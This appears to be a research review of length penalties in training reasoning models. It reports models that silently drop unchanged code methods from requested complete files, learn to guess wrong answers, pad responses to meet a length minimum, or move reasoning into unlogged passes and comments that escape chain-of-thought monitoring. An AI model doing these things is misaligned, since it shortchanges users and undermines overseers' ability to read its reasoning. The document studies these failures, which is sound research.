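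The curve implies that changing the format saves tokens mostly by shortening the response, with the accuracy usual for that length. Matching the length to each question could save much more. If GPT-4o had stopped exactly at each question's threshold, it would have averaged 121 tokens on the multiple-choice questions at its best possible accuracy, compared with 415 when told to be concise. But nobody knows the thresholds in advance. A method that first asked the model to guess how many tokens it needed did slightly worse than the instruction to ignore grammar, and used more tokens.

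All of these results come from prompting, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Training could lower the thresholds by teaching the model to do more reasoning per token. The results also come from chat models writing a few hundred tokens about mathematics, so the curve may look different for reasoning models that write thousands.

### Clipped reasoning during training

Li, Duo and their colleagues at Xiaomi found that a 30-billion-parameter model developed a clipped style they hadn't asked for. They alternated training phases that rewarded only accuracy with compression phases, which also penalized length on questions the model answered correctly every time. During compression, the model started writing fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" and mixing formulas into half-sentences. Most of the ordinary language returned when the reward went back to accuracy alone. Both changes recurred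 when the researchers repeated the cycle.

Much of the saving disappeared along with the style. The first compression phase shortened the average response by 21% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. After the next accuracy phase, responses were only 10% shorter than at the start, and after the second cycle only 3% shorter. This timing suggests that part of the saving came from wording, but the researchers described the style from reading outputs and didn't measure how much it saved. Some of the saving seems to have come from more than wording, since the shortest responses, on easy problems, stayed short.

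It isn't clear why the style reverted. Fuller sentences may help on hard problems, or the model may return to the language it learned first once nothing rewards brevity.

A more extreme possibility is a shorthand that works for the model but people can't read. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project in the fall 2025 cohort of the SPAR research program, describes an attempt to produce one for study. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, gave it a token budget in each prompt, and rewarded it for correct answers close to that budget. They found no good example of reasoning that was both unreadable and useful.

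Moderate pressure made the model more concise. After a short run with budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, it wrote about 270 tokens on the 10-token budget, with 86.5% accuracy. On the 500-token budget, its accuracy was 88.8%, and it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the budget.

Heavier pressure mostly led to guessing. After a long run with a budget of 50 tokens, the model had learned to match the budget exactly and had largely stopped doing useful calculation. On a question about a race, it twice wrote the wrong answer, "The result is 14 meters," without calculating anything. In another run, the team lowered the budget gradually. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens and stayed generally readable, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

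This is only weak evidence that length budgets leave reasoning readable. The model was small, and the main reward penalized responses for being too short as well as too long, unlike ordinary length penalties. The researchers say that larger models or better rewards might produce compressed reasoning that works.

### Suppressing marker words

Some methods target marker words such as "Wait," "Hmm" and "Alternatively" instead of length, in the hope of reducing needless checking.

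One way is to suppress the listed words during decoding, when software picks each token. The software lowers the model's scores for those words, either by a fixed amount or so far that they almost never appear, and then picks as usual. The model's parameters don't change.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words, including ordinary ones such as "but," "now" and "any." They call the method NoWait. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) banned eight words. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) at Meta lowered the scores of 50 words without banning them.

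| Study | Model and test | Change in length | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | −31% | 66.7%, 68.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | −14% | 66.7%, 64.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Kimi-VL, visual reasoning | −60% | 34.8%, 27.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter model, six mathematics tests | −31% | 43.9%, 44.0% |
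| Lotfi and colleagues | QwQ-32B, five tests | −10% | 79.0%, 80.7% |

Accuracy barely changed in most of these tests. QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to two more correct answers out of 150, because the test has only 30 questions and the NoWait team ran it five times. But large token savings can noticeably reduce accuracy, as they did in the visual test. They also did so in the smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output and lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 under NoWait.

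Ding and colleagues' model also learned by imitation, yet its average accuracy held steady, probably because they capped responses at 8,192 tokens and the model often hit that limit before finishing. Suppression cut the share of failures caused by excessive reflection or truncation from 86% to 37%. Finishing more answers may have hidden losses elsewhere, and accuracy did fall by just under two points on each of the two AIME tests.

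The Meta study gives better evidence that these words affect the course of the reasoning. It focused on quantized models, which store their parameters with less precision to save memory, and which often reason at greater length because of it. One heavily quantized model with 1.5 billion parameters found the right answer and then abandoned it on 139 MATH problems without the penalty and 58 with it. Across several versions of that model, the penalty shortened reasoning by an average of 12% to 23%, depending on its strength. Penalizing 50 random tokens instead had almost no effect, while penalizing mathematical and formatting tokens made the reasoning up to 41% longer and reduced accuracy. The accuracy gains for individual models are probably slightly too high, because the team reported each model's results at its best penalty strength.

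Developers can also discourage marker words during training. Ding and colleagues sampled half the rollouts for each question with the words banned, and gave extra weight to the successful ones. Their model's average response became 15% shorter and its accuracy rose by 4.0 points, although ordinary GRPO alone raised it by 2.7 points.

The software company JetBrains used a direct penalty on a model it released. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version that was supposed to answer directly but began to reason in its visible answers, with "Wait" in sentence after sentence. The team adopted a penalty modeled on the one in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, which lowers in steps the reward for a correct answer as the number of listed words grows. Near the end of training on mathematics, responses averaged 0.6 such words with the penalty and 7.3 without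 it.

### What a falling count of "Wait" shows

A model can keep checking its work without words like "Wait." In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) took a response about arranging books on a shelf and sampled four new continuations from a point where the model had written "Wait." All four began a check, but only two used the word. The other two started with "Let me double-check" and "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake." At a later "Wait" in the same response, three of four continuations went straight to the result. The same word had therefore introduced both a check the model would probably have made anyway and one that was optional.

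The team found that "Wait" tends to be less probable when it introduces a needless confirmation of a correct step. Suppressing "Wait" only when it had a low probability shortened responses by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, with nearly the same accuracy. The models could still begin necessary checks with other words.

NoWait also lets a model check its work. On one algebra problem, the original Qwen3-32B went through essentially the same derivation five times. With the words banned, the model dropped most of the repetition but still rejected a false solution and substituted the remaining one into both equations.

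A clipped style also lowers the count of marker words. In the tank example, the line "33 − 3 + 10 = 40" confirms the answer by working backward to the original amount, without using any marker words. In the Xiaomi study, "but" became rarer during compression and more common again afterward. This could happen because the model was checking less or because it was only dropping connecting words.

Mellum 2 probably did more than swap words. Its rate of marker words fell from 0.75 to 0.21 per 1,000 characters. Together with the counts per response, these rates imply that responses shrank from very roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. The figures don't show how many checks the model still made.

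A lower count of marker words with stable accuracy also doesn't prove that the checking was useless. If the model still checks its work in other words, the result doesn't show what would happen if it stopped. If it has stopped, the test may contain too few problems where checking matters to show a drop in accuracy. Ding and colleagues found twice as many marker words in wrong answers as in right ones, but hard problems can cause both more errors and more checking.

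The results also depend on which words researchers count. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a keyword list to detect reflection in a DeepSeek model, and "wait" made up about 97% of the cases it found. A model that only replaced "Wait" with an unlisted phrase would seem to have almost stopped reflecting. By contrast, *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) points out that the word lists in *SELFDOUBT* (2026), a method for estimating a model's uncertainty, don't include "wait". Word counts used to detect reasoning in the answer section or to measure backtracking have the same weakness.

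Fixed lists of marker words work across several existing models. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found similar marker words in models from Alibaba and OpenAI and in one specialized in finance. But these models had not been trained against the list. Once training penalizes particular words, a model can get a higher reward by using others, so the list becomes a worse measure just when the developer relies on it.

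Researchers can easily read too much into counts of reflective words. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counted a response as reflective if it contained an expression such as "wait" or "verify." A model trained to set up the physics before solving the problem used fewer of these expressions, which the researchers took as a sign that it relied less on revising its own work. That may be true, but the training examples may also have taught the model to write differently.

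Classifying what each step does is a better approach. *SELFDOUBT* separates words that express doubt from words for concrete checks, such as recalculating a value or substituting it back into an equation. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a language model to judge whole steps. But its instructions count a step as reflection only if it refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning, and they exclude plain calculation, so the backward check of the tank would still not count.

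## Shorter answers that leave out part of the work

A model can also shorten its output by leaving out part of the work. It can skip a check, skim a text it should read closely, or return only part of a document that the user wanted whole. Under a length penalty, this raises the reward whenever grading during training doesn't test for the missing part.

A length penalty can favor skipping work even when the work improves the answer. Suppose a model trained with the linear penalty, at γ = 0.00005, gets a question right 90% of the time in 3,000 tokens. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. Checking its work takes another 1,000 tokens, which lowers the reward for a right answer from 0.85 to 0.80. The check must then raise accuracy to about 95.6% to keep the average reward the same. If it raises accuracy only to 94%, the average reward falls to 0.752, and training favors dropping the check.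 A check for errors that the grader doesn't test for always lowers the average reward, because it adds tokens without raising the graded accuracy.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, use the term "credit confounding" for this failure to separate essential steps from superfluous ones. The problem also arises outside mathematics. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that recommends search queries, points out that an output may be short because the request was obvious or because the model ignored the input and guessed a popular query.

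### A spelling check and a code change

In a two-week project in early 2026, two researchers looked for such omissions in Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on about 2,400 mathematics problems, sampling eight rollouts for each. They used Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, which lowers the reward only for correct answers. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though they gave it only one attempt per problem. They then tested it on tasks unlike its training problems.

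One task was to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single mistake, "independant." The original model went through the text word by word and gave the right count in 94% of attempts, compared with 84% for the trained model. In half of its failures, the trained model checked whole paragraphs at a time, a method it adopted at the start of its reasoning. This took far fewer tokens, but it reported no errors. The trained model could still read word by word, and did so when the researchers asked it to think step by step.

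Each figure comes from only 100 attempts at the same text, so there were only about eight failures in paragraph reading. The researchers put the gap at 2.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 50 comparisons. They also compared the trained model with the original, not with a model trained without a penalty, so some of the drop may come from the mathematics training itself.

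The other task came from a benchmark for reorganizing code. The model had to take one method out of a class (a unit of code that groups related functions, called methods), turn it into a standalone function, update every reference to it, and return the complete working code. This time the researchers included a model trained without a penalty. They compared it with their most compressed model, which they had trained for 60 further steps at α = 0.6. They made 50 attempts at each task.

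On two of the tasks, the compressed model's accuracy dropped sharply. The model wrote the standalone function correctly and copied out the class up to the place where the old method had been. It often stopped there, leaving out all the later methods, which needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, the model's accuracy fully recovered.

The researchers regard this as a mild form of laziness, in which the model makes every important change and leaves out only text that the user already has. The recovery supports that interpretation. But the request was for complete code, and a user who pasted the answer over the old file would lose the missing methods. A second language model read the chain of thought and could not detect the decision to stop copying.

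Mathematics problems offer nothing comparable to copy, so the model had probably learned a general habit of leaving things out rather than a trick for passing a code test. On 100 ordinary user requests, however, a judge model found that it gave too little or too much information about as often as a model trained without the penalty. The researchers found no serious side effects overall, although the model refused fraud-related requests more tersely and acknowledged relying on a hint more often.

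### Collapse into immediate wrong answers

Both shortcuts left most of the model's ability intact, but longer training can destroy it. In four runs, Li and Duo's team at Xiaomi continued compression training on a 7-billion-parameter model well past the point where the training was useful. Questions the model had already mastered made up 10%, 20%, 40% or 90% of the training mix. Accuracy on AIME problems held steady or rose slightly at first, then collapsed in every run, and it collapsed sooner in runs with more mastered questions. After the collapse, the model gave a wrong final answer with no reasoning before it.

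The team calls the cause "advantage hacking." In their account, the model learns to fail a question in few tokens because this is rewarded more than solving it and incurring the length penalty. The behavior then spreads across questions, as compression does. Nothing corrects it, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong.

The team's reward formula provides a test of this account. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The length penalty applies only when all rollouts for a question are correct. It is zero up to the group's median length, then rises linearly to 1 for the longest rollout. The table applies the formula to eight rollouts and shows each reward with its advantage in brackets. As in these four runs, the advantage is the reward minus the group average, without division by the standard deviation.

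| Tokens | All eight correct | Only the shortest wrong | All eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 (+0.25) | 0 (−0.875) | 0 (0) |
| 2,000 | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.125) | 0 (0) |
| 3,000 | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.125) | 0 (0) |
| 4,000 (two rollouts) | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.125) | 0 (0) |
| 6,000 (two rollouts) | 0.5 (−0.25) | 1 (+0.125) | 0 (0) |
| 8,000 | 0 (−0.75) | 1 (+0.125) | 0 (0) |
| Group average | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0 |

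A rollout never gains by being wrong. When the 1,000-token answer is wrong instead of right, its reward falls by one point and its advantage drops from +0.25 to −0.875. Even the 8,000-token answer, which gets the full penalty, has a reward of 0 when it is right, and no wrong answer gets more than that. When all eight answers are wrong, the shortest has no higher advantage than the longest, so training doesn't favor failing quickly.

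GRPO doesn't credit a rollout for its effect on the others, so a wrong answer doesn't benefit from raising the group average. A single wrong answer switches off the penalty for the other seven rollouts, which raises the average from 0.75 to 0.875. Only the seven correct rollouts gain from this, and the higher average makes the wrong one's advantage even lower.

The explanation therefore does not follow from the published formula. It would follow if the length penalty also applied when every answer was wrong. The last column would then show the same advantages as the first, and training would reinforce short failures. The formula does distinguish questions the model always gets wrong from mastered ones, although the team writes that GRPO-style methods fail to do so. The team also excluded questions the model always failed from these runs. The account is right that once a model fails a question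 on every attempt, the reward can't restore its ability to answer that question. This may explain why the collapse lasts, but not why it starts.

### What else could cause the collapse

A simpler possibility is that the model learns to answer immediately, and immediate answers to AIME problems are usually wrong. In a group of correct answers, every response longer than the median loses reward. The team recalculates the median from current rollouts at each step, so it falls as the responses get shorter. The maximum penalty stays the same even when all the responses are short. If the median were 400 tokens and the longest response 410, the longest would still lose a full point.

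Training on mastered questions can thus continue until the model answers them with almost no reasoning, and it then reasons less on other questions too. In Li and Duo's main experiment, compression on mathematics alone also shortened answers to programming problems by 32%. This account fits the order in which the runs collapsed, since runs with a larger share of mastered questions have fewer hard ones on which hasty answers reduce the reward. In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues likewise found that easy questions came to determine the length of answers.

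*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) reports a second collapse, in Qwen3-8B trained with the relative penalty at α = 0.2. A wrong answer earned 0 and a right one always earned more than 0.8, so the model had no incentive to answer wrongly. Accuracy still began to fall after 40 steps. The table gives accuracy and average tokens before training, at a checkpoint before the collapse, and after the collapse.

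| Test | Original model | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | 95.4%, 2,370 | 95.4%, 1,323 | 94.6%, 250 |
| MATH500 | 93.4%, 5,577 | 94.2%, 2,874 | 86.0%, 507 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.1%, 15,326 | 71.9%, 9,266 | 32.1%, 2,037 |

The collapsed model lost less than one point on the grade-school problems but 42 points on AIME. It probably shortened all its responses to a length that is enough only for easy questions. If it had learned to fail on purpose, its score on the easy questions would likely have dropped too. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* similarly reports that accuracy drops abruptly once responses are shorter than the model needs.

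Results can also vary by chance between training runs. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B twice with the same bonus for short correct answers, starting from different random seeds. The original model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with 5,553 tokens per response. One run ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, the other at 59.6% with 591. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is safe.

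All of these measurements come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a rough indication of whether released models also stop reasoning too early. Across 25 models, wrong answers were on average 23% longer than right ones, and for OpenAI's GPT-5 they were 86% longer. Only two models gave shorter answers when they were wrong. If stopping too early were widespread, wrong answers would tend to be shorter. But hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors, so the averages could hide some cases of it.

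### Rewards for short wrong answers

Quick failure does pay if the reward favors brevity even in wrong answers. One of the rewards that Lee and colleagues tested was:

reward = correctness − 0.3 × length / 8,192

A wrong answer gets a reward of about −0.02 at 500 tokens and about −0.29 at 8,000. If a model has less than about a 27% chance of solving a hard question in 8,000 tokens, it gets a higher average reward by guessing wrongly in 500. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies even a difference of a few tokens. After 1,200 steps, accuracy on MATH500 had fallen from 88.8% to 68.0%, and the average response had shrunk to 561 tokens.

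The team concludes that penalties that vary smoothly with the length of wrong answers make collapse almost inevitable, and all eight configurations they classed this way did collapse. However, in three of the eight, the published formula deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones. This weakens the evidence, because the team's explanation requires the opposite.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, found a different kind of harm. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a bonus for short correct answers, then repeated the training while also giving the bonus for short wrong answers. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

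| Bonus for brevity | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| Correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Rewarding short wrong answers removed nearly all of the saving. The team attributes this to short wrong answers and long right ones earning similar rewards, which leaves the model without a clear signal to shorten its right answers. Under the team's weights, the wrong answer can even earn more, because the shortest response gets about 1.19 for its length and the longest 0.05, while being correct adds only 0.9. That should encourage guessing, so it is puzzling that the responses stayed long. Training lasted only 100 steps, and the team doesn't report repeating this comparison.

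### Reasoning that disappears without a penalty

Models sometimes stop reasoning even when no length penalty applies, as did the research-forecasting model whose output shrank to nine tokens. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, that model received 3 points for the right choice, −3 for the wrong one, and between −1 and 1 points for the format, regardless of the output's length.

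The training did cap each response at 3,600 tokens, and the cap may have acted as a hidden length penalty. Rewards dropped just before the output shrank, possibly because long responses hit the cap before reaching an answer. A nine-token response avoids that risk. The reasoning also seems to have added little accuracy on this task. A version trained to output only the choice scored 77.1%, higher than any version trained to reason first.

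To bring the reasoning back, the team began penalizing responses under 600 characters. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice, which met the minimum length without doing the reasoning.

The same thing happened on questions about sound recordings. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward shrank responses almost to nothing. A developer therefore needs a comparison run without a length penalty to find out whether the penalty caused a loss of reasoning.

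### Remedies

Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removes the direct reward for failing quickly. The linear and relative penalties already do this, but Qwen3-8B and one of the two Qwen3-1.7B runs still collapsed.

Several teams also limit the penalty to questions that the model already answers reliably. Li and Duo apply it only to questions where every rollout is correct. Dai and colleagues rank the questions in each batch by their share of correct rollouts and penalize length only for the top 20%. With this change, their model remained stable for 100 steps and averaged 83.4% accuracy over five tests, up from 81.9% before training, with responses about half as long. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) targets only unusually long responses in groups where every answer is correct. On AIME 2024, this reduced token use by 78% and raised accuracy. But requiring reliable answers isn't a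 complete safeguard, because the Xiaomi runs collapsed despite having this condition.

As an additional safeguard, Xiaomi stops compression when accuracy on a validation set begins a sustained decline while length is still falling. In the team's main run, accuracy fell by 0.3 points when responses were 19% shorter and by 2.7 points when they were 37.5% shorter.

Lee and colleagues instead adjust the penalty during training, strengthening it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and weakening it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more. Their model used 62% fewer tokens on MATH500 and scored 88.4%, almost the same as before, but its accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. In the runs that collapsed, they noticed a warning sign about 200 steps before accuracy fell, when the rewards within each group were all the same for more than half of the groups.

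Early stopping works only if the validation questions are hard enough. On grade-school problems, the collapsed Qwen3-8B would have looked healthy even though it had lost more than half its accuracy on AIME. The questions must also cover the work a model might leave out. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B penalized only correct answers, stopped after 160 steps and saw no sign of collapse, but their model still left methods out of its code. They noticed because the coding benchmark required the complete class.

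## Computation that token counts do not record

A shorter response does not always take less computation, because models differ in how much they compute for each token. A system can also do work that isn't included in the token count, for instance by running several copies of the model at once.

### From tokens to computation

For each token it generates, a model is usually estimated to perform two arithmetic operations per active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. It multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Many large models send each token through only a few of their specialized parts, so a model with 100 billion parameters might use 10 billion for each token and perform about 20 billion operations.

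This approximation can reverse a comparison based on tokens. On MATH, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model wrote fewer tokens per response than the 1.5-billion-parameter one (about 4,000 against 5,200) but performed more operations (about 56 trillion against 16 trillion). The larger model was more accurate, which may have justified the extra computation.

The approximation leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers in each layer, this work takes about 524,000 operations for every earlier token (4 × 32 × 4,096). After 10,000 tokens, it adds about 5 billion operations per new token to the 14 billion from the approximation. After about 27,000 tokens, it doubles the computation for each new token. The approximation also leaves out the computation for reading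 the prompt and the time the hardware spends moving data in and out of memory, which often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. It also assumes that the model uses each active parameter only once per token.

### Repeated passes through the network

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends each token through some or all of its layers several times before it produces the next token. Each pass reuses the same parameters, so the model gets deeper without getting larger. It writes no text between passes, so token counts do not record the extra computation.

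In a 2026 article, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains how much computation and memory looped transformers use. Ouro-Thinking, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer runs per token. Counting each parameter once gives 5.2 billion operations per token, but the real figure is closer to 20 billion, about the same as for an ordinary model four times the size. Ouro's design includes a gate that can pick an earlier pass to supply the output, but the released software still computes all four passes. Looping saves the memory that extra parameters would need, but not the memory that holds earlier tokens, because each pass needs its own record of them.

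Suppose an ordinary model writes 3,000 tokens with one pass per token, and a looped model of the same size writes 1,000 tokens with four passes per token. The looped model's response is two-thirds shorter but takes 4,000 passes instead of 3,000, about a third more computation. If both answers are correct, the linear penalty at γ = 0.00005 still gives the looped model a higher score, 0.95 compared with 0.85.

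Extra passes can improve a model's performance. Raschka describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) that lets the user choose the number of loops. Its performance on a test of common sense largely leveled off after about eight loops, while its performance on grade-school mathematics and programming benefited from more. The model has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it, so it performs 36 layer computations per token with eight loops and 260 with 64. The token count does not record this difference.

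It is less clear whether such designs also shorten the written reasoning. In *Full-Bandwidth Transformer* (2026), researchers fed a model's final internal state for one token into its computation for the next. Their 1-billion-parameter model wrote shorter reasoning on MATH500 without losing accuracy. The shortening disappeared after they trained the model to follow instructions, and they did not check whether a larger ordinary model would also have written less.

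Looping can still reduce computation. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, the same number of parameters and the same memory for earlier tokens. The researchers estimate that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

### Several attempts at once

A system can also run several copies of a model on the same problem and then choose or combine their answers. If the hardware can run the copies in parallel, eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each take about as long as one but use 8,000 tokens in total. The table compares this with the two single attempts above. All the systems use a network of the same size.

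| System | Tokens in the returned response | Tokens generated | Total passes | Passes one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, one pass per token | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One attempt, four passes per token | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Eight attempts, one pass per token | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

How long the user waits depends largely on the number of passes that must happen one after another. By that measure the eight parallel attempts are the fastest system in the table, although they use the most computation. They involve about 4 million pairs of tokens, compared with 32 million for a single response of 8,000 tokens, because each attempt relates its tokens only to its own earlier ones. Choosing among the answers adds some computation back.

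Meta trained its model Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time. According to Meta's announcement, several agents (copies of the model that each work on the problem) reason in parallel, which improves results on hard problems without making the user wait much longer. Meta designed this feature, so it did not emerge from training as a way to avoid the penalty. Still, the waiting time, or the token count of a single agent, would greatly understate the computation behind an answer.

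### Tool calls and code comments

Agents also write text to operate tools, such as a search query or a program to run. A count that covers only the thinking section leaves out any reasoning in this text, as it does reasoning in the answer section.

Code comments, notes in a program that the computer ignores, can hold a full chain of thought. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) told four models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI to reason only in comments, only in executable code, in both, in an ordinary chain of thought, or not at all. Without a token limit, comments matched or beat the ordinary chain of thought in most combinations of model and test. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved every grade-school problem when reasoning in comments, but 89% with an ordinary chain of thought. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, three of the four models solved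 only 3% to 10% when told not to reason in writing, so the written steps mattered there.

However, at least for Gemini, moving the reasoning into comments did not remove the need for it. Su and colleagues tested the models on AIME problems, limiting each method to a fraction of the tokens the model had used without a limit. With 30% or 50% of the tokens, Gemini's accuracy with comments fell to 0%, possibly because many responses ended before they reached an answer. xAI's Grok 4.1 still solved 90% of the problems with 30% of its tokens. Su and colleagues asked for the comments in the prompt, so their results show that models can reason in comments, but not that a length penalty teaches them to.

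Running a program is different, because some of the work then happens outside the model. A program of 50 tokens might test a million candidate numbers. At 100 operations per test, it would perform 100 million operations, less than 1% of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to write a single token. A model that replaces pages of trial and error with such a program is more efficient, even though the token count leaves out the program's work. The same isn't true when the tool is another language model, whose tokens may take as much computation as the first model's.

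### GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning

A model can also carry out steps inside the network without writing them down, as it might in the one-line version of the tank calculation. Recent frontier models can do this on much harder problems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports that at medium effort, Astra's chains of thought were substantially shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. OpenAI writes that Astra seems to have a "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning." A model has less need to write down a step it can do internally, but training can also reduce its propensity to write steps down without making it any more able to do them internally.

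The evidence for greater ability is strong. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing a chain of thought, the model could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks required an immediate numeric answer, so Astra could not have put its reasoning in a tool call or explanation instead. OpenAI adds that tests by the UK AI Security Institute also suggest that the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

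*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra's reasoning was the shortest among the models compared and the hardest for a standard file compressor to shrink, which suggests that it contained little repetition. Astra also often left out elementary steps, such as intermediate lines of algebra.

Some of the shortening may reflect better problem solving. Raschka argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct in writing. The pattern appeared before Astra, when GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, used 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. Luna would still have used less computation if Sol has more than 1.8 times as many active parameters.

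An ordinary model uses no additional computation for steps it does internally, so leaving them unwritten saves as much as clipped notation does. In a model with recurrent depth, each token may require more computation, which can cancel some or all of the saving.

It therefore matters whether Astra uses recurrent depth. The technology publication *The Information* reported that it does. According to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth means the number of operations that must happen in sequence to produce one token. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers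 as GPT-4.

The limit rules out dozens of passes through a network as deep as GPT-4, but it only loosely constrains total computation per token, because a model can also do more work within each layer. Even a doubling of depth could be a substantial change. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought. If that held over a larger range, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post warns that the estimate is uncertain and that reusing layers probably helps less than adding new ones. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that Astra might have an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI has set low for now.

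### Ability, design and learned shortcuts

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the model before reasoning training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The LessWrong author draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, likewise reports a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Larger models and more training data both tend to lower perplexity, so the correlation alone does not show what produces the ability.

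A base model's perplexity is fixed before any length penalty applies, so models can become better at unwritten reasoning without a penalty. A penalty could still make them reason this way more often, because it favors correct responses that leave steps unwritten.

This evidence neither shows nor rules out that a length penalty shortened Astra's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought through grading. But it said this while explaining why Astra had become better at controlling what its chain of thought contains, and a penalty on total length might not count as direct grading. To isolate the effect of a penalty, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without it, then test both with written reasoning switched off.

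Recurrent depth and parallel agents usually begin as design choices. If the developer fixes the number of loops, a length penalty cannot change it. But some designs, such as *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), which Raschka also describes, let a trained part of the network decide how many passes each token gets. A penalty on tokens would not count extra passes, so a model trained with one could learn to replace a written sentence with more passes, even where that took more computation. A model that decides how many helper agents to start would have a similar incentive if the penalty counted only its own tokens. These are predictions from the reward formulas, not experimental findings.

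Penalizing passes instead of tokens would remove both incentives. With a penalty of 0.00005 per pass, the looped response in the table would score 0.80 if correct and the ordinary one 0.85, the reverse of their order under the token penalty. The eight parallel attempts together would score 0.60. A pass penalty would still favor leaving steps unwritten in an ordinary model, because that saves computation.

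## Evidence that penalties remove redundant reasoning

Much of the saving from length penalties is probably real. Reasoning models often write text that adds nothing to the answer, and several teams have cut responses by a third or more with little or no loss of accuracy. In one case, a coding agent finished its tasks in about half as many rounds of work, which shorter wording alone could not achieve.

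### Why models write text they do not need

Ordinary training does little to discourage useless text. As Lee and colleagues point out, a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that training reinforces whatever appeared in high-scoring rollouts, whether or not it helped. A pattern that happened to accompany right answers can become a habit and persist after it stops being useful, much as animals keep organs they no longer need.

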